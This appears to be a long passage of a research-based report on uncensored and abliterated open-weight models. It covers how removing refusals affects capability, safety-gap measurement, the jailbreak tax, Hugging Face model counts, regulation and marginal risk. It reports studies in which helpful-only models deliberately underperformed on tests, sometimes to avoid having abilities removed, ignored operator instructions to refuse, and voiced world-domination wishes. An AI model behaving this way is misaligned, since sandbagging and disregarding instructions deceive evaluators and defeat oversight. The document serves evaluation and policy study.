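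Refusals could not have served the same purpose. CAISI reported that when US and UK government testers examined Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro by November 4. Stokel-Walker found that by November 11 an uploader on Hugging Face was already advertising an unrestricted version. The capabilities of such a version depend largely on what Moonshot left out of the training.

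### What filtering costs defenders

Filtering makes a model worse at writing exploits for security teams as well as for attackers, so a team running K3.1 Pro on its own machines can expect it to fail about twice as often as the unfiltered version would. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review, but filtering makes the model worse at that work.

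A company can lift a model's refusals for an approved user, but this doesn't give the model knowledge it never acquired. Open models have also served as a fallback when commercial models refused. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked leading commercial models to help analyse its logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Its defenders instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). A model with most of its knowledge of attacks filtered out might have been of little use for this.

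Biologists face a similar loss, because filtered protein models are worse at predicting how viral proteins mutate, and these predictions are useful in designing vaccines. A vaccine laboratory can restore the model's ability for about $80, but so can anyone else who has the sequences.

A developer could instead keep a complete version for vetted users and publish a reduced one. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that makes this cheaper by concentrating the sensitive knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer removes before release. Defenders who need the complete version would have to pass the developer's checks, which would put newcomers and lone researchers at a disadvantage.

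### Laws on models built for abuse

In 2023 Gorwa and Veale found that sites hosting models fell between the laws on online platforms and the laws on AI, and largely regulated themselves. National rules have since influenced Hugging Face's policy. Before uploading anything, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that it "could be used" to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists this as applying to Australian users. The duty is much broader than a ban on models designed for harm. Read literally, it applies to almost any uncensored chatbot, since most could write terrorist propaganda.

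The UK has taken a narrower approach. Its Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, set out an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to create sexual abuse images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. Creating such an image is itself a crime, so a developer could not lawfully red-team its model to check whether it would produce one. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let it authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to run these tests.

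The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for, so it would probably not cover a person who uploads an uncensored text model for general use. Extending it to all models without refusals would be difficult, because these models also have lawful uses and much of the security industry would then need to be authorised as testers.

US lawmakers have publicly voiced alarm about uncensored models. In late April 2026, members of the House of Representatives watched NCITE, the terrorism research consortium, demonstrate abliterated models. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said in a video afterwards that it was frightening how readily available the models were and how people could use them to "build weapons of mass destruction". An executive order of June 2 directed agencies to set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release and a classified test of their hacking abilities.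 Because the review is voluntary and happens before release, it places no duty on anyone who removes a model's refusals once it is public.

By the summer, Washington was also debating restrictions on open-weight models in general, and the break-in at Hugging Face gave both sides arguments. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony* reports that the attacking agent ran on an OpenAI model and that a Chinese open model helped contain it.

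Draft Chinese rules from October 2026 would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict the export of AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model such as K3.1 Pro is much harder to classify under these rules than a dedicated malware tool. K3.1 Pro can exploit most of the flaws in Moonshot's test, and anyone abroad can download it.

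## How reliable these models are as test instruments

People disagree about who should have models that don't refuse, but they mostly assume that such a model is the original without the refusals. Companies rely on this assumption when they measure a helpful-only version before a release, as do researchers who compare a chatbot with Jinx and people who cite an abliterated model as evidence of what criminals can now do. The assumption fails if removing the refusals damages the model's abilities or leaves a model that doesn't reliably use them. The evidence on abilities is fairly reassuring, at least for larger models, but the evidence on whether models reliably use them is much less so.

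### Scores before and after

Zhao and Dong gave the Jinx models and their originals 100 harmful requests and three standard tests of ability. These consisted of about 500 instructions that software can check, such as a minimum word count, 448 graduate-level science questions, and 64 maths problems. The Jinx models refused between 0% and 3% of the harmful requests. Three of the ten pairs, with all figures in percent, show how the other scores moved:

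| Model | Harmful requests refused | Instruction-following | Science | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89 | 70.93 | 66.85 | 87.11 |
| Jinx version | 0 | 69.96 | 62.56 | 80.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86 | 73.15 | 60.27 | 81.64 |
| Jinx version | 0 | 69.87 | 59.10 | 81.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84 | 71.12 | 57.59 | 75.00 |
| Jinx version | 0 | 68.58 | 51.51 | 63.28 |

Most scores fell a little. The maths test is small, with each problem worth about 1.6 points, so the 32B model's seven-point loss amounts to four or five problems and could be partly chance. Chance can't explain the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's drop from 72% to 24% on the maths test after the change, although its science score fell by only about four points. Zhao and Dong call the overall loss "minor", which is fair for the larger models but not for Qwen3-1.7B.

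Maths performance may fall most because a solution takes many steps and one mistake can ruin it. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the alteration raises the chance of a mistake at each step from 1% to 4%. The chance of a flawless solution then falls from 82% to 44%. On a one-step quiz question, the same damage would lower the chance of a correct answer only from 99% to 96%. Planning a cyberattack is more like the maths problem than the quiz, so an almost unchanged quiz score is weak evidence that an altered model can still manage a long task as well as the original.

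### Accuracy after abliteration

Abliteration usually has very little effect on knowledge test scores. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 exam questions from many subjects after suppressing their refusal direction. No score changed by more than 2.1 points, and four of the six rose slightly. Suppressing a random direction instead, as a control, changed no score by more than 0.6 points.

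Maths scores are again less predictable. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared several abliteration tools on the same models. Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese open-weight model, originally solved 70.9% of a set of school maths problems. It solved 52.1% after treatment with one tool, and 72.4% and 70.5% after treatment with two others. A Mistral model's maths scores hardly changed with any of the three. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap inside some models. However, his main results count remaining refusals only for the tool that lowered Yi's score, so the other two may have preserved its maths ability partly by removing less of its refusal behaviour.

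Scores on knowledge and maths can also miss changes in what a model asserts. A forum post, *What does abliteration actually cost*, reports that an abliterated Qwen3.5-27B lost less than one point on a broad knowledge exam, but 5.75 and 6.87 points on the two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. That drop is hard to interpret because, as *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* explains, people have found ways to get two-thirds of the multiple-choice items right without seeing the question. That post therefore abandons multiple-choice scoring. It reports that the altered model became more likely to state the popular falsehood, although a simple classifier reading its internal state could still detect that it had the true answer. If that holds up, a tester could mistake a change in how the model answers for lost knowledge.

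Abliteration can also change a model's judgement on tasks unrelated to refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had two ordinary models and their abliterated versions predict whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall, week by week for 18 weeks, from the same evidence. Although the ordinary models never refused, the abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Google's Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also used fewer words of doubt when criticising their own decisions. Stated confidence fell slightly for Gemma and rose for Qwen. None of the four models could predict the market.

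This evidence covers only two model families and one unusual task, but it matters for tests in which a model acts over many steps, because an over-optimistic model may continue a plan that the original would have abandoned, or the reverse. Fafuła also had to discard one complete run because the abliterated Gemma file came with an outdated prompt template, which garbled the model's instructions. A tester who had not checked would have attributed the difference to abliteration.

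### Refusals that survive

An abliterated model may still refuse many harmful requests. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, made 42 abliterated models from ten originals and gave each one 972 harmful prompts. According to an automatic judge, the originals refused 80.2% on average and the abliterated versions refused 31.5%. The abliterated models mostly kept their abilities, with each model's average change across five ability tests falling between a loss of 4.2 points and a gain of 0.9.

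The averages hide large differences between methods. Google's Gemma 4 31B refused 89.3% of the prompts before any change. It refused 90.1% after one method, 0.6% after another and 40.4% after a third. When Young corrected the third method for a feature of the model's design, refusals fell by another 20 points, but the model's scores fell by an average of 21 points across the ability tests and by 53 points on one coding test. The results of a hacking test on that corrected version would mostly reflect this damage.

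Repeating the process on the same model also changed the refusal rate. When Young ran it a second time on two small models, changing only the random starting point and in a few cases a technical setting, the rate moved by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. Some public versions refused far fewer prompts than Young's own, including one of Qwen3.8-27B that refused 1.4%, compared with 14.0% for his best. His search had a fixed budget, so his figures show what a modest effort achieves, not how far a determined person could go. Testers can therefore infer little about how often a model will refuse from the label "abliterated", and they need to measure it.

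Capability reports don't always let readers distinguish refusals from ignorance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes three biology tests that mark any answer wrong unless it exactly matches the reference answer, and it doesn't report refusals separately for them. A model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions but refuses a quarter of them at random would score 45%, and readers couldn't tell whether the missing 15 points came from refusals or ignorance. For another test, the developer publishes both the refusal rate and the accuracy on the questions the model answered, which would show the gap.

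### What the fellows found

Retraining a model to comply creates different problems. The most detailed evidence comes from a study of helpful-only fine-tuning by researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS. They found several faults in each of the five existing models they tested: the Jinx version of Qwen3-32B, an abliterated Qwen3.5, and Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

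| Fault | Models in which the fellows reported it |
|---|---|
| Harmful views or advice on unrelated questions | Jinx often; abliterated Qwen; Sonnet 4 much more rarely than Jinx |
| Leftover refusals | Sonnet 4.5, and to some extent Opus 4.5 |
| Regret after complying | Jinx, Sonnet 4.5 |
| Agreement with users' delusions | Jinx, abliterated Qwen, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 |
| Compliance despite instructions to refuse | Most of them |
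| Deliberate underperformance, well above the ordinary version's | Opus 4.5 |

Leftover refusals make the model under test look less capable, and so safer, than it is. Sonnet 4.5's helpful-only version still refused on a standard set of harmful requests and on several other tests, even though its developer had full access to the model and every reason to want full compliance.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, distorts a result in the same direction but is harder to spot, because a wrong answer looks like ignorance. The fellows gave the models simple arithmetic, a goal, and information suggesting that a high score would get in the way of that goal. The ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it. The helpful-only version explicitly put the goal ahead of accuracy and underperformed much more often. This is to be expected from a model trained to do whatever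 the prompt asks, and a tester can avoid it by not supplying such a goal. But a real test of dangerous abilities creates a similar conflict, because a high score may lead the company to restrict the model.

Regret matters mainly in longer tests, where a red team may need the model to stay in role as a criminal over dozens of steps. After Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 had answered a harmful request, the fellows asked about the answer, and the models often disowned it as inappropriate. The fellows didn't measure whether regret makes a model stop halfway through a task or work less hard at it, but repeated apologies for the plan would make its portrayal of a competent criminal less realistic.

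A model that agrees with users' delusions could distort an uplift study. If a participant has misunderstood the procedure, the model may tell them to carry on, where a good assistant would correct the mistake. If the participant then fails, the study underestimates how much a helpful-only model without this flaw, or a criminal's more candid accomplice, could have helped.

Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt, an operator's standing instructions to a model, instructed them to refuse, though they could follow other system prompts. This undermines a use that Hartford and Ko and colleagues both have in mind, in which a group starts with a model that doesn't refuse and adds its own rules. The model may not follow those rules, at least when they are given in a prompt.

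Jinx had the worst character faults. In answers to eight open-ended questions, it often suggested dangerous or criminal acts, expressed a wish for world domination, and sometimes invented instructions to "ignore human laws and values". Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general. Sonnet 4's version was milder and tended to wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Zhao and Dong's scores did not capture these faults because they measured only refusals and ability. The 32B version of Jinx was close to the original in ability.

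OpenAI had a similar experience with the helpful-only GPT-4o it used for internal evaluations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the model recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. OpenAI's researchers think helpful-only training probably caused this. Further training on harmless data written by people made it worse.

These faults weaken the comparison that red-teamers use to judge safety training. If a helpful-only model gives worse answers than the ordinary one, part of the difference comes from the missing refusals and part from the faults introduced by removing them. A tester who attributes the whole difference to safety training will overestimate its effect.

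### Politically sensitive questions

Alibaba trained its Qwen models not to discuss topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, so removing their refusals gives an unusually clear view of how a model answers questions it would otherwise refuse. One of the fellows later published figures for Qwen3.5. When it reasoned before answering, the ordinary model refused about 21% of such questions and gave answers framed in the party's favour to another 72.5%. The abliterated version refused none, and 96.5% of its answers favoured the party.

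Abliteration removed the refusals, but party-line answers replaced them. The helpful-only Claude versions gave such answers to between 0% and 7% of these questions. Jinx was in between, with 55% censored answers, mostly favouring the party. Training can shape the content of an answer as well as the decision to give one, so stripping a model's refusals may not reveal what it "really" knows.

### Training a coherent character

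To find out where the faults came from, the fellows trained their own helpful-only models, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. The simplest method used examples of compliance with harmful requests, plus maths problems to preserve general ability. The resulting models had many of the same faults. They expressed harmful views, which generally grew as training went on, frequently expressed regret, agreed with delusions, and responded poorly to instructions to refuse. Replacing the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data produced no serious misalignment, so retraining alone was not the cause.

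The wording of the examples may matter as much as their subject. In a week of informal experiments, another researcher found that examples giving plain instructions in a neutral style caused much less misalignment than examples in which the assistant sounded obedient or enthusiastic. Extremely harmful examples, such as those about torture, caused no more misalignment than examples about more ordinary crimes. A likely explanation is that a model learns what sort of character would write the examples. If it sees only an assistant cheerfully explaining how to hurt people, it might guess that the assistant is cruel, or that it is an ordinary assistant that has broken its own rules. The second guess would explain the regret.

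As a remedy, the fellows wrote a "constitution" that describes how a helpful-only model should behave, including that it should obey an operator's instructions to refuse and should not censor political subjects. They added conversations about this document to the training and used a judge model to reward replies that fitted it. In a further version, they also trained the models on synthetic documents based on the constitution.

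The resulting models still complied with harmful requests, but they expressed fewer harmful views, followed instructions to refuse much better, and showed less censorship. The versions trained on the synthetic documents rarely expressed regret and usually said they had no feelings or ethical qualms about the answer. The fellows also looked for signs that the training had only hidden the misalignment. When they first gave the models harmful requests, misalignment rose slightly in the versions trained on synthetic documents but stayed far below that of the other helpful-only models. Informal searches found no reliable trigger for it.

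Several faults remained:

- The models still often agreed with delusions, although the fellows had trained against it.
- They behaved worse when they answered without reasoning first.
- They were colder. A user who mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something else often got an answer that ignored the bereavement.
- Asked whether their training was helpful-only or the ordinary kind that also teaches harmlessness, they often chose the ordinary kind.

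The versions trained on synthetic documents had the most coherent character, but they deliberately underperformed on the arithmetic test significantly more than the ordinary models or the fellows' other helpful-only models. They sometimes did so even without a goal in the prompt, reasoning that they wanted the company to deploy them or wanted to avoid having abilities removed. Such a model might be the best choice for playing a criminal in conversation but a bad one for measuring a dangerous skill. A tester could reduce the risk of underestimating a skill by testing more than one helpful-only version and relying on the highest score.

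Starting from a base model instead of a finished assistant doesn't avoid the problem. The fellows found that compliance training often produced more misalignment in base models than in finished assistants. Ko and colleagues do report, however, that their helpful-only model refused 30% less than the best alternative without losing general ability.

### The safety gap

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, has tried to turn the difference between a model with and without its refusals into a number. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as the product of two measurements:

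effective dangerous capability = compliance with dangerous requests × accuracy on related harmless questions

The safety gap is how much this figure rises when someone removes the safeguards. The researchers measured compliance with questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and accuracy with a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They removed refusals from Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and from several Qwen2.5 models by abliterating some versions and retraining others on as few as 51 harmful examples.

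On biology, the smallest Llama answered about 55% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and the largest about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed either figure. But most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. If a model's score is its accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate, the smallest and largest models would score about 0.52 and 0.81 at 95% compliance. With the safeguards in place and 5% compliance, the largest would score about 0.04.

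Larger models show more dangerous capability once their safeguards are removed, but the ordinary versions score about the same at every size because most of them refuse nearly everything. Someone who tested only the ordinary versions would conclude that the 405-billion-parameter model was no more dangerous than the smallest. The one exception was the unaltered Llama 3.3 70B, which complied far more than the others.

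The formula probably understates the growth, because random guessing would get a quarter of four-option questions right. After a standard correction for guessing, 55% becomes 40% and 85% becomes 80%, so the larger model has about twice the knowledge of the smaller one, rather than one and a half times as much.

The toolkit can also be used to check how removing refusals affects the quality of a model's answers, which depends on the method. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Retrained models typically scored 10 to 30 points below their originals, with smaller losses in larger models, while abliterated models stayed close to theirs. The multiple-choice scores had shown no such loss. Dombrowski and colleagues read the multiple-choice answers from the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D, so a model could score well without writing a sentence.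 This also lets anyone with the weights measure this kind of knowledge without removing the refusals first.

The Jinx and FAR.AI results both suggest that larger models lose less capability when retrained, which is encouraging because their dangerous abilities matter most. Character flaws don't follow the same pattern, since Opus 4.5, the most capable model the fellows tested, was the one that deliberately underperformed.

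### Willing is not the same as able

FAR.AI's formula multiplies two scores from different sets of questions, which assumes that a model answers a dangerous question as accurately as a harmless one on the same subject. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be too high if it doesn't. FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), adds that its datasets are small and may not fully reveal what a model can do, which could make the result too low.

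Jailbreaks show how badly the assumption can fail. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), researchers made models refuse subjects with checkable answers, such as school maths, and then jailbroke them. They count only the answers the model gave, and define the tax as the share of the original accuracy that is missing:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

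If a model solved 80% of the problems before jailbreaking and 40% after, the jailbreak tax is 50%. The largest loss was 92%, according to Young's 2026 review. A jailbroken model can therefore seem to cooperate while giving nearly useless answers, which is another reason to prefer a helpful-only model for capability tests.

Abliterated models usually lose much less capability, but their compliance can still increase more than their skill. Young's review describes an experiment in which removing the refusal direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another experiment, abliterated coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but how often they succeeded depended on their size.

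Helpful-only models can also understate the danger, because a determined attacker may do more than remove refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI therefore retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might, trying to teach it skills as well as remove its refusals. OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges in a programming environment. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" threshold in both fields.

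Even without the faults the fellows found, a helpful-only version shows only what a model will do with the skills it already has. Its test results are a minimum estimate of what a well-equipped attacker could get from the weights, because the attacker can keep training the model after the developer's tests end.

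## What another release adds to what is already available

Even an accurate test of what a model can do without its refusals doesn't settle whether publishing it would cause harm. If criminals can already download something just as good, one more model gives them nothing new. People who publish models without refusals often argue on these grounds that the marginal risk is close to zero. Limbach and colleagues gave this as a reason for releasing their attacker model. The general argument runs as follows:

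- Anyone can remove the refusals from any open-weight model.
- Removal is cheap.
- Models as capable as the new one are already public.
- A further release therefore adds almost no risk.

One reasonable way to judge a release is to compare it with its alternatives. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for this, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, estimates how much of that risk exists without open models, and assesses how well existing defences work against it. The analyst then gives evidence of how much risk the published weights add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

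When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little research to measure the marginal risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't compare a model systematically with existing tools. A publisher who claims that a release's marginal risk is "close to zero" therefore has to show it for that release.

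### Removing refusals from newer models

The claim that refusals can be removed from any open-weight model is mostly right, but removal works better on some models than others. The developer of a newer removal method reports that the standard methods increasingly fail on recent releases. Young tested this by comparing five newer models with older ones from the same or a closely related line, using the same prompts and nominal search budget for each.

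After the standard removal methods, the newer models refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than their predecessors. After the newer method, they refused between 26 points less and 34 points more. Removing refusals had not become consistently harder, and the result could depend on the test. Google's newer Gemma kept more refusals than the older one because of a set of requests for malicious code, but it kept fewer on the public test sets. Young's comparison uses a single run of the newer method per model, so the figures for that method are less certain.

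Defences have helped against the attack they were built for, but not always against others. Young's review of earlier work describes training that cut the success rate of one removal method from 53% to 10% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It also describes defences against harmful retraining that still let abliteration succeed 79% to 98% of the time.

Size hasn't protected models either. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), which proposes testing before release whether a model's refusals can be removed, reports that people have stripped the refusals from large open-weight models within days of the models' release. Hadley wrote that nobody outside the companies knew whether this would work on the newest and largest releases. Since then, uploaders have offered versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro that they describe as unrestricted, but their descriptions are weak evidence of how completely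 the refusals were removed.

### What removal costs

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports what some early efforts to remove safety training required. One team stripped most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Another used 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make a Llama 2 model comply with nearly every request it had previously refused.

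The work also takes less skill than it once did. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that it used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. An automated program can finish in a few minutes. Schwartz must be referring to small models, because a $400 laptop can't hold one with a trillion parameters. The largest models require powerful hardware that someone has to rent or own, which Hadley calls "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property".

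The ease of removing a model's safeguards is a better defence for someone who uploads an uncensored copy than for the company that published the original. If anyone can remove the safeguards in minutes, the uncensored copy saves its users only those minutes. Nearly all the added risk then came from publishing the weights, so the developer can't cite the ease of removal as a reason to think its release harmless.

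### How many uncensored models there are

10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged copies of them. People published around 89 new originals a month until late 2025, when an automated tool for removing refusals appeared. Over the next four and a half months, the average was about 338 a month.

In October 2025, no model in the data had the tool's label. In November, 132 did, more than half of that month's output, and the share was 54% in early 2026. The number of accounts producing such models rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. The tool probably accounts for most of the increase in output, but not all of it. If it made 54% of 338 models a month, people were making about 155 a month in other ways, well above the old average of 89. That average covers 22 months, so output may already have been climbing before the tool appeared.

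Other researchers have reached quite different totals:

| Study | How it found the models | Period covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Keyword searches and the full output of known producers, sorted by an AI classifier | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 12,360, including copies, merged models and 178 harmful datasets |
| Lin and colleagues | Family relations among models and datasets | Up to July 2025 | 11,598, of which 74.5% are compressed copies |
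| Sokhansanj | Keywords in names, tags and descriptions | Up to September 2025 | 8,608 |

Part of the difference comes from what each study looked for. Sokhansanj's keywords include "roleplay", which would catch some models that were never altered to remove refusals. 10a Labs sorted its search results with a single pass of GPT-5, which rejected 30% of them as irrelevant. No human checked its decisions, so its error rate is unknown. All three studies count pages on Hugging Face, where one set of weights can appear many times.

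### Finding models by their relatives

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) took a different approach because many uncensored models aren't labeled as such. Testing every model was impractical. Hugging Face held about 700,000 language models by mid-2024, and at a minimum of ten minutes each, installing them all on a single machine would have taken more than 13 years.

The researchers began with 17,104 candidate models from keyword searches, a model directory and the models behind uncensored applications. They labelled 1,218 of these as uncensored and 1,218 as safety-trained, and also labelled 171 training datasets. They then mapped each model to the models and data it came from, whether by further training, merging, compression or copying. Finally, they trained a neural network on the labelled cases to predict from these links and the written descriptions whether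 a model is censored, and used it to label the rest.

One model's description, for instance, did not mention its safety protections, but the method identified the model from its links to a training dataset known to contain harmful material and to an uncensored base model. In tests on the labelled models, the method was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching. Because the labels came largely from developers' own descriptions, the test measures how well the method recovers what developers report.

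Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to a sample of 106 models. The models marked as uncensored complied with 69% of the requests on average, and the censored ones with 23%. The marking method made some errors. For example, it marked a small Llama 3.2 model as uncensored, although Meta had given it safety training, because the model's description warned that its output could be unpredictable.

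Lin and colleagues' most important choice was to count any model without proper safeguards as "uncensored", including those that never had any. Their most downloaded "uncensored" model is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral, which accounts for the figure of over 19 million downloads in the paper's summary. Three Mistral models and four from the older GPT-Neo and GPT-J families together make up about 40% of all downloads in the study. Many of the people who downloaded them were presumably building ordinary software.

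Sokhansanj's total is probably a better guide to demand. The 8,608 repositories had 43.1 million downloads, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hugging Face doesn't report how many people those downloads represent. One person can add a download every day by running a model on newly rented machines, and a company can serve thousands of customers from a single download.

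### Copies and persistence

Most copies are compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. Most of the people who make them do not remove the refusals themselves. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers, who remove refusals, and 1,011 repackagers, who make the compressed copies. Only 24% of producers also repackage.

Most producers (61%) have published only one model, but three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies. The largest of these accounts, which takes public requests, made 36% of the copies. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 original models.

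These models are hard to withdraw because copies stay up under other accounts, in other file formats and on other sites after a producer's page disappears. One of the three big repackaging accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but 10a Labs reports that copies remain in circulation. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they studied had spread to five other platforms. Weidmann, whose program removes refusals, told NPR that he is working to keep it available in case sites take abliterated models down.

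Models that have already been released will still be available next year, which supports the argument that a further release changes little. But the thousands of copies do not offer a wide range of abilities. Most are repackaged versions of the same models, and 41% of the repositories 10a Labs found hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. An uploader can fairly claim that another 8-billion-parameter chatbot adds almost nothing, but the number of existing copies does not support the same claim about a far stronger model.

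The substitutes also comply less often than their labels suggest. Lin and colleagues measured 69% compliance, close to the 74% Sokhansanj found for a separate set of 20 altered models. Someone who downloads one at random may still be refused about a quarter of the time, so a new release that complies with everything can be an improvement even if it is no more capable.

### Ease of use

On GitHub, 10a Labs found about 30 new applications built on uncensored models a month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, months before the removal tool appeared and the number of new uncensored models jumped. This suggests that the supply of models was not what limited people from building applications.

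The rise coincided with the growth of Ollama, a service that lets people install models easily. Of the 1,643 applications, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation, and only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama offers it by default, according to 10a Labs. This evidence rests on timing and covers only public code, but it is consistent with people wanting a working program and not caring much which model it uses.

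A release can therefore add risk just by being easier to install, even if it adds no new ability. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of this point in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They consider a company whose competitor has an equally capable model with weaker safeguards against misuse. They argue that the company could weaken its own safeguards without raising the total risk only if malicious users knew about the competitor's model, could easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using the two together.

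A new uncensored model may help criminals even when similar models are already available. A criminal may know only the famous models, or may be unable to run an open one. Models also have different strengths, so the existing ones are unlikely to match a new one in every respect. Sokhansanj cites a team that combined two models to make ransomware. The team got basic malware from an uncensored model, then had a more capable model with its safety training intact refine it. An uncensored model can therefore be useful for the one step that the best chatbots refuse, even if it is worse than they are in every respect.

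The best substitute for a given user, then, is the best one they know about and can get working, and it may be an ordinary chatbot. Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, put nearly 2,500 requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, only two of which had had their refusals removed. The models fully refused 57% of the time. They refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with about two-thirds of requests on subjects such as operational security and planning. Removing refusals therefore helps a terrorist much more with explosives than with those other subjects, where the ordinary version usually helps anyway.

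The internet is another substitute, perhaps the one defenders of open release mention most. Tech Against Terrorism tested it by having software run equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person could find in a comparable time. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond the search results. That is a low bar, but it means that "it's all on the internet" is not always true.

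### When a release is better than its substitutes

In July 2026, government testers measured how much the open-weight release of Kimi K3 added to the hacking capabilities already available (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They compared it with GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at cyberattacks, and with the strongest closed models from US companies, whose outer safeguards were switched off.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
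|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a simulated 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on a test of writing exploits | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 got six steps further in a simulated network attack than the best open substitute, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so real networks should be harder. K3 added nothing on the most serious kind of exploit, because it never produced one. An open model as good as the closed ones would have raised the success rate on these exploits from zero to about half.

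How much a new release adds can depend on which model it is compared with. In Moonshot's own hacking test, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, the company's previous model, but slightly fewer than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a competing open model.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in 2025 is the best-known case of a developer making such a comparison in advance. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI judged that the release might add some biological capability, but would not add much.

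Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that comparing a new model with those already available sets a moving target, and that the company chose this standard itself without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The next developer could then compare its own model with these as well.

A developer can also argue that someone else would soon publish an equal model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open one. If so, a company that published the weights of today's strongest model would give attackers roughly six months' early access. That is a limited addition, but it is enough time for many break-ins, and defenders would lose those months to find and repair flaws before attackers had the model.

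Larger models tend to add more. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that the gap between a model with and without its safeguards often widens with model size. A model specially trained to attack can also be well ahead of its substitutes without being large, as Limbach and colleagues' attacker was.

### Putting numbers on it

These considerations fit into a simple expression:

marginal risk = malicious users reached × capability gained over their best substitute × harm that gain allows

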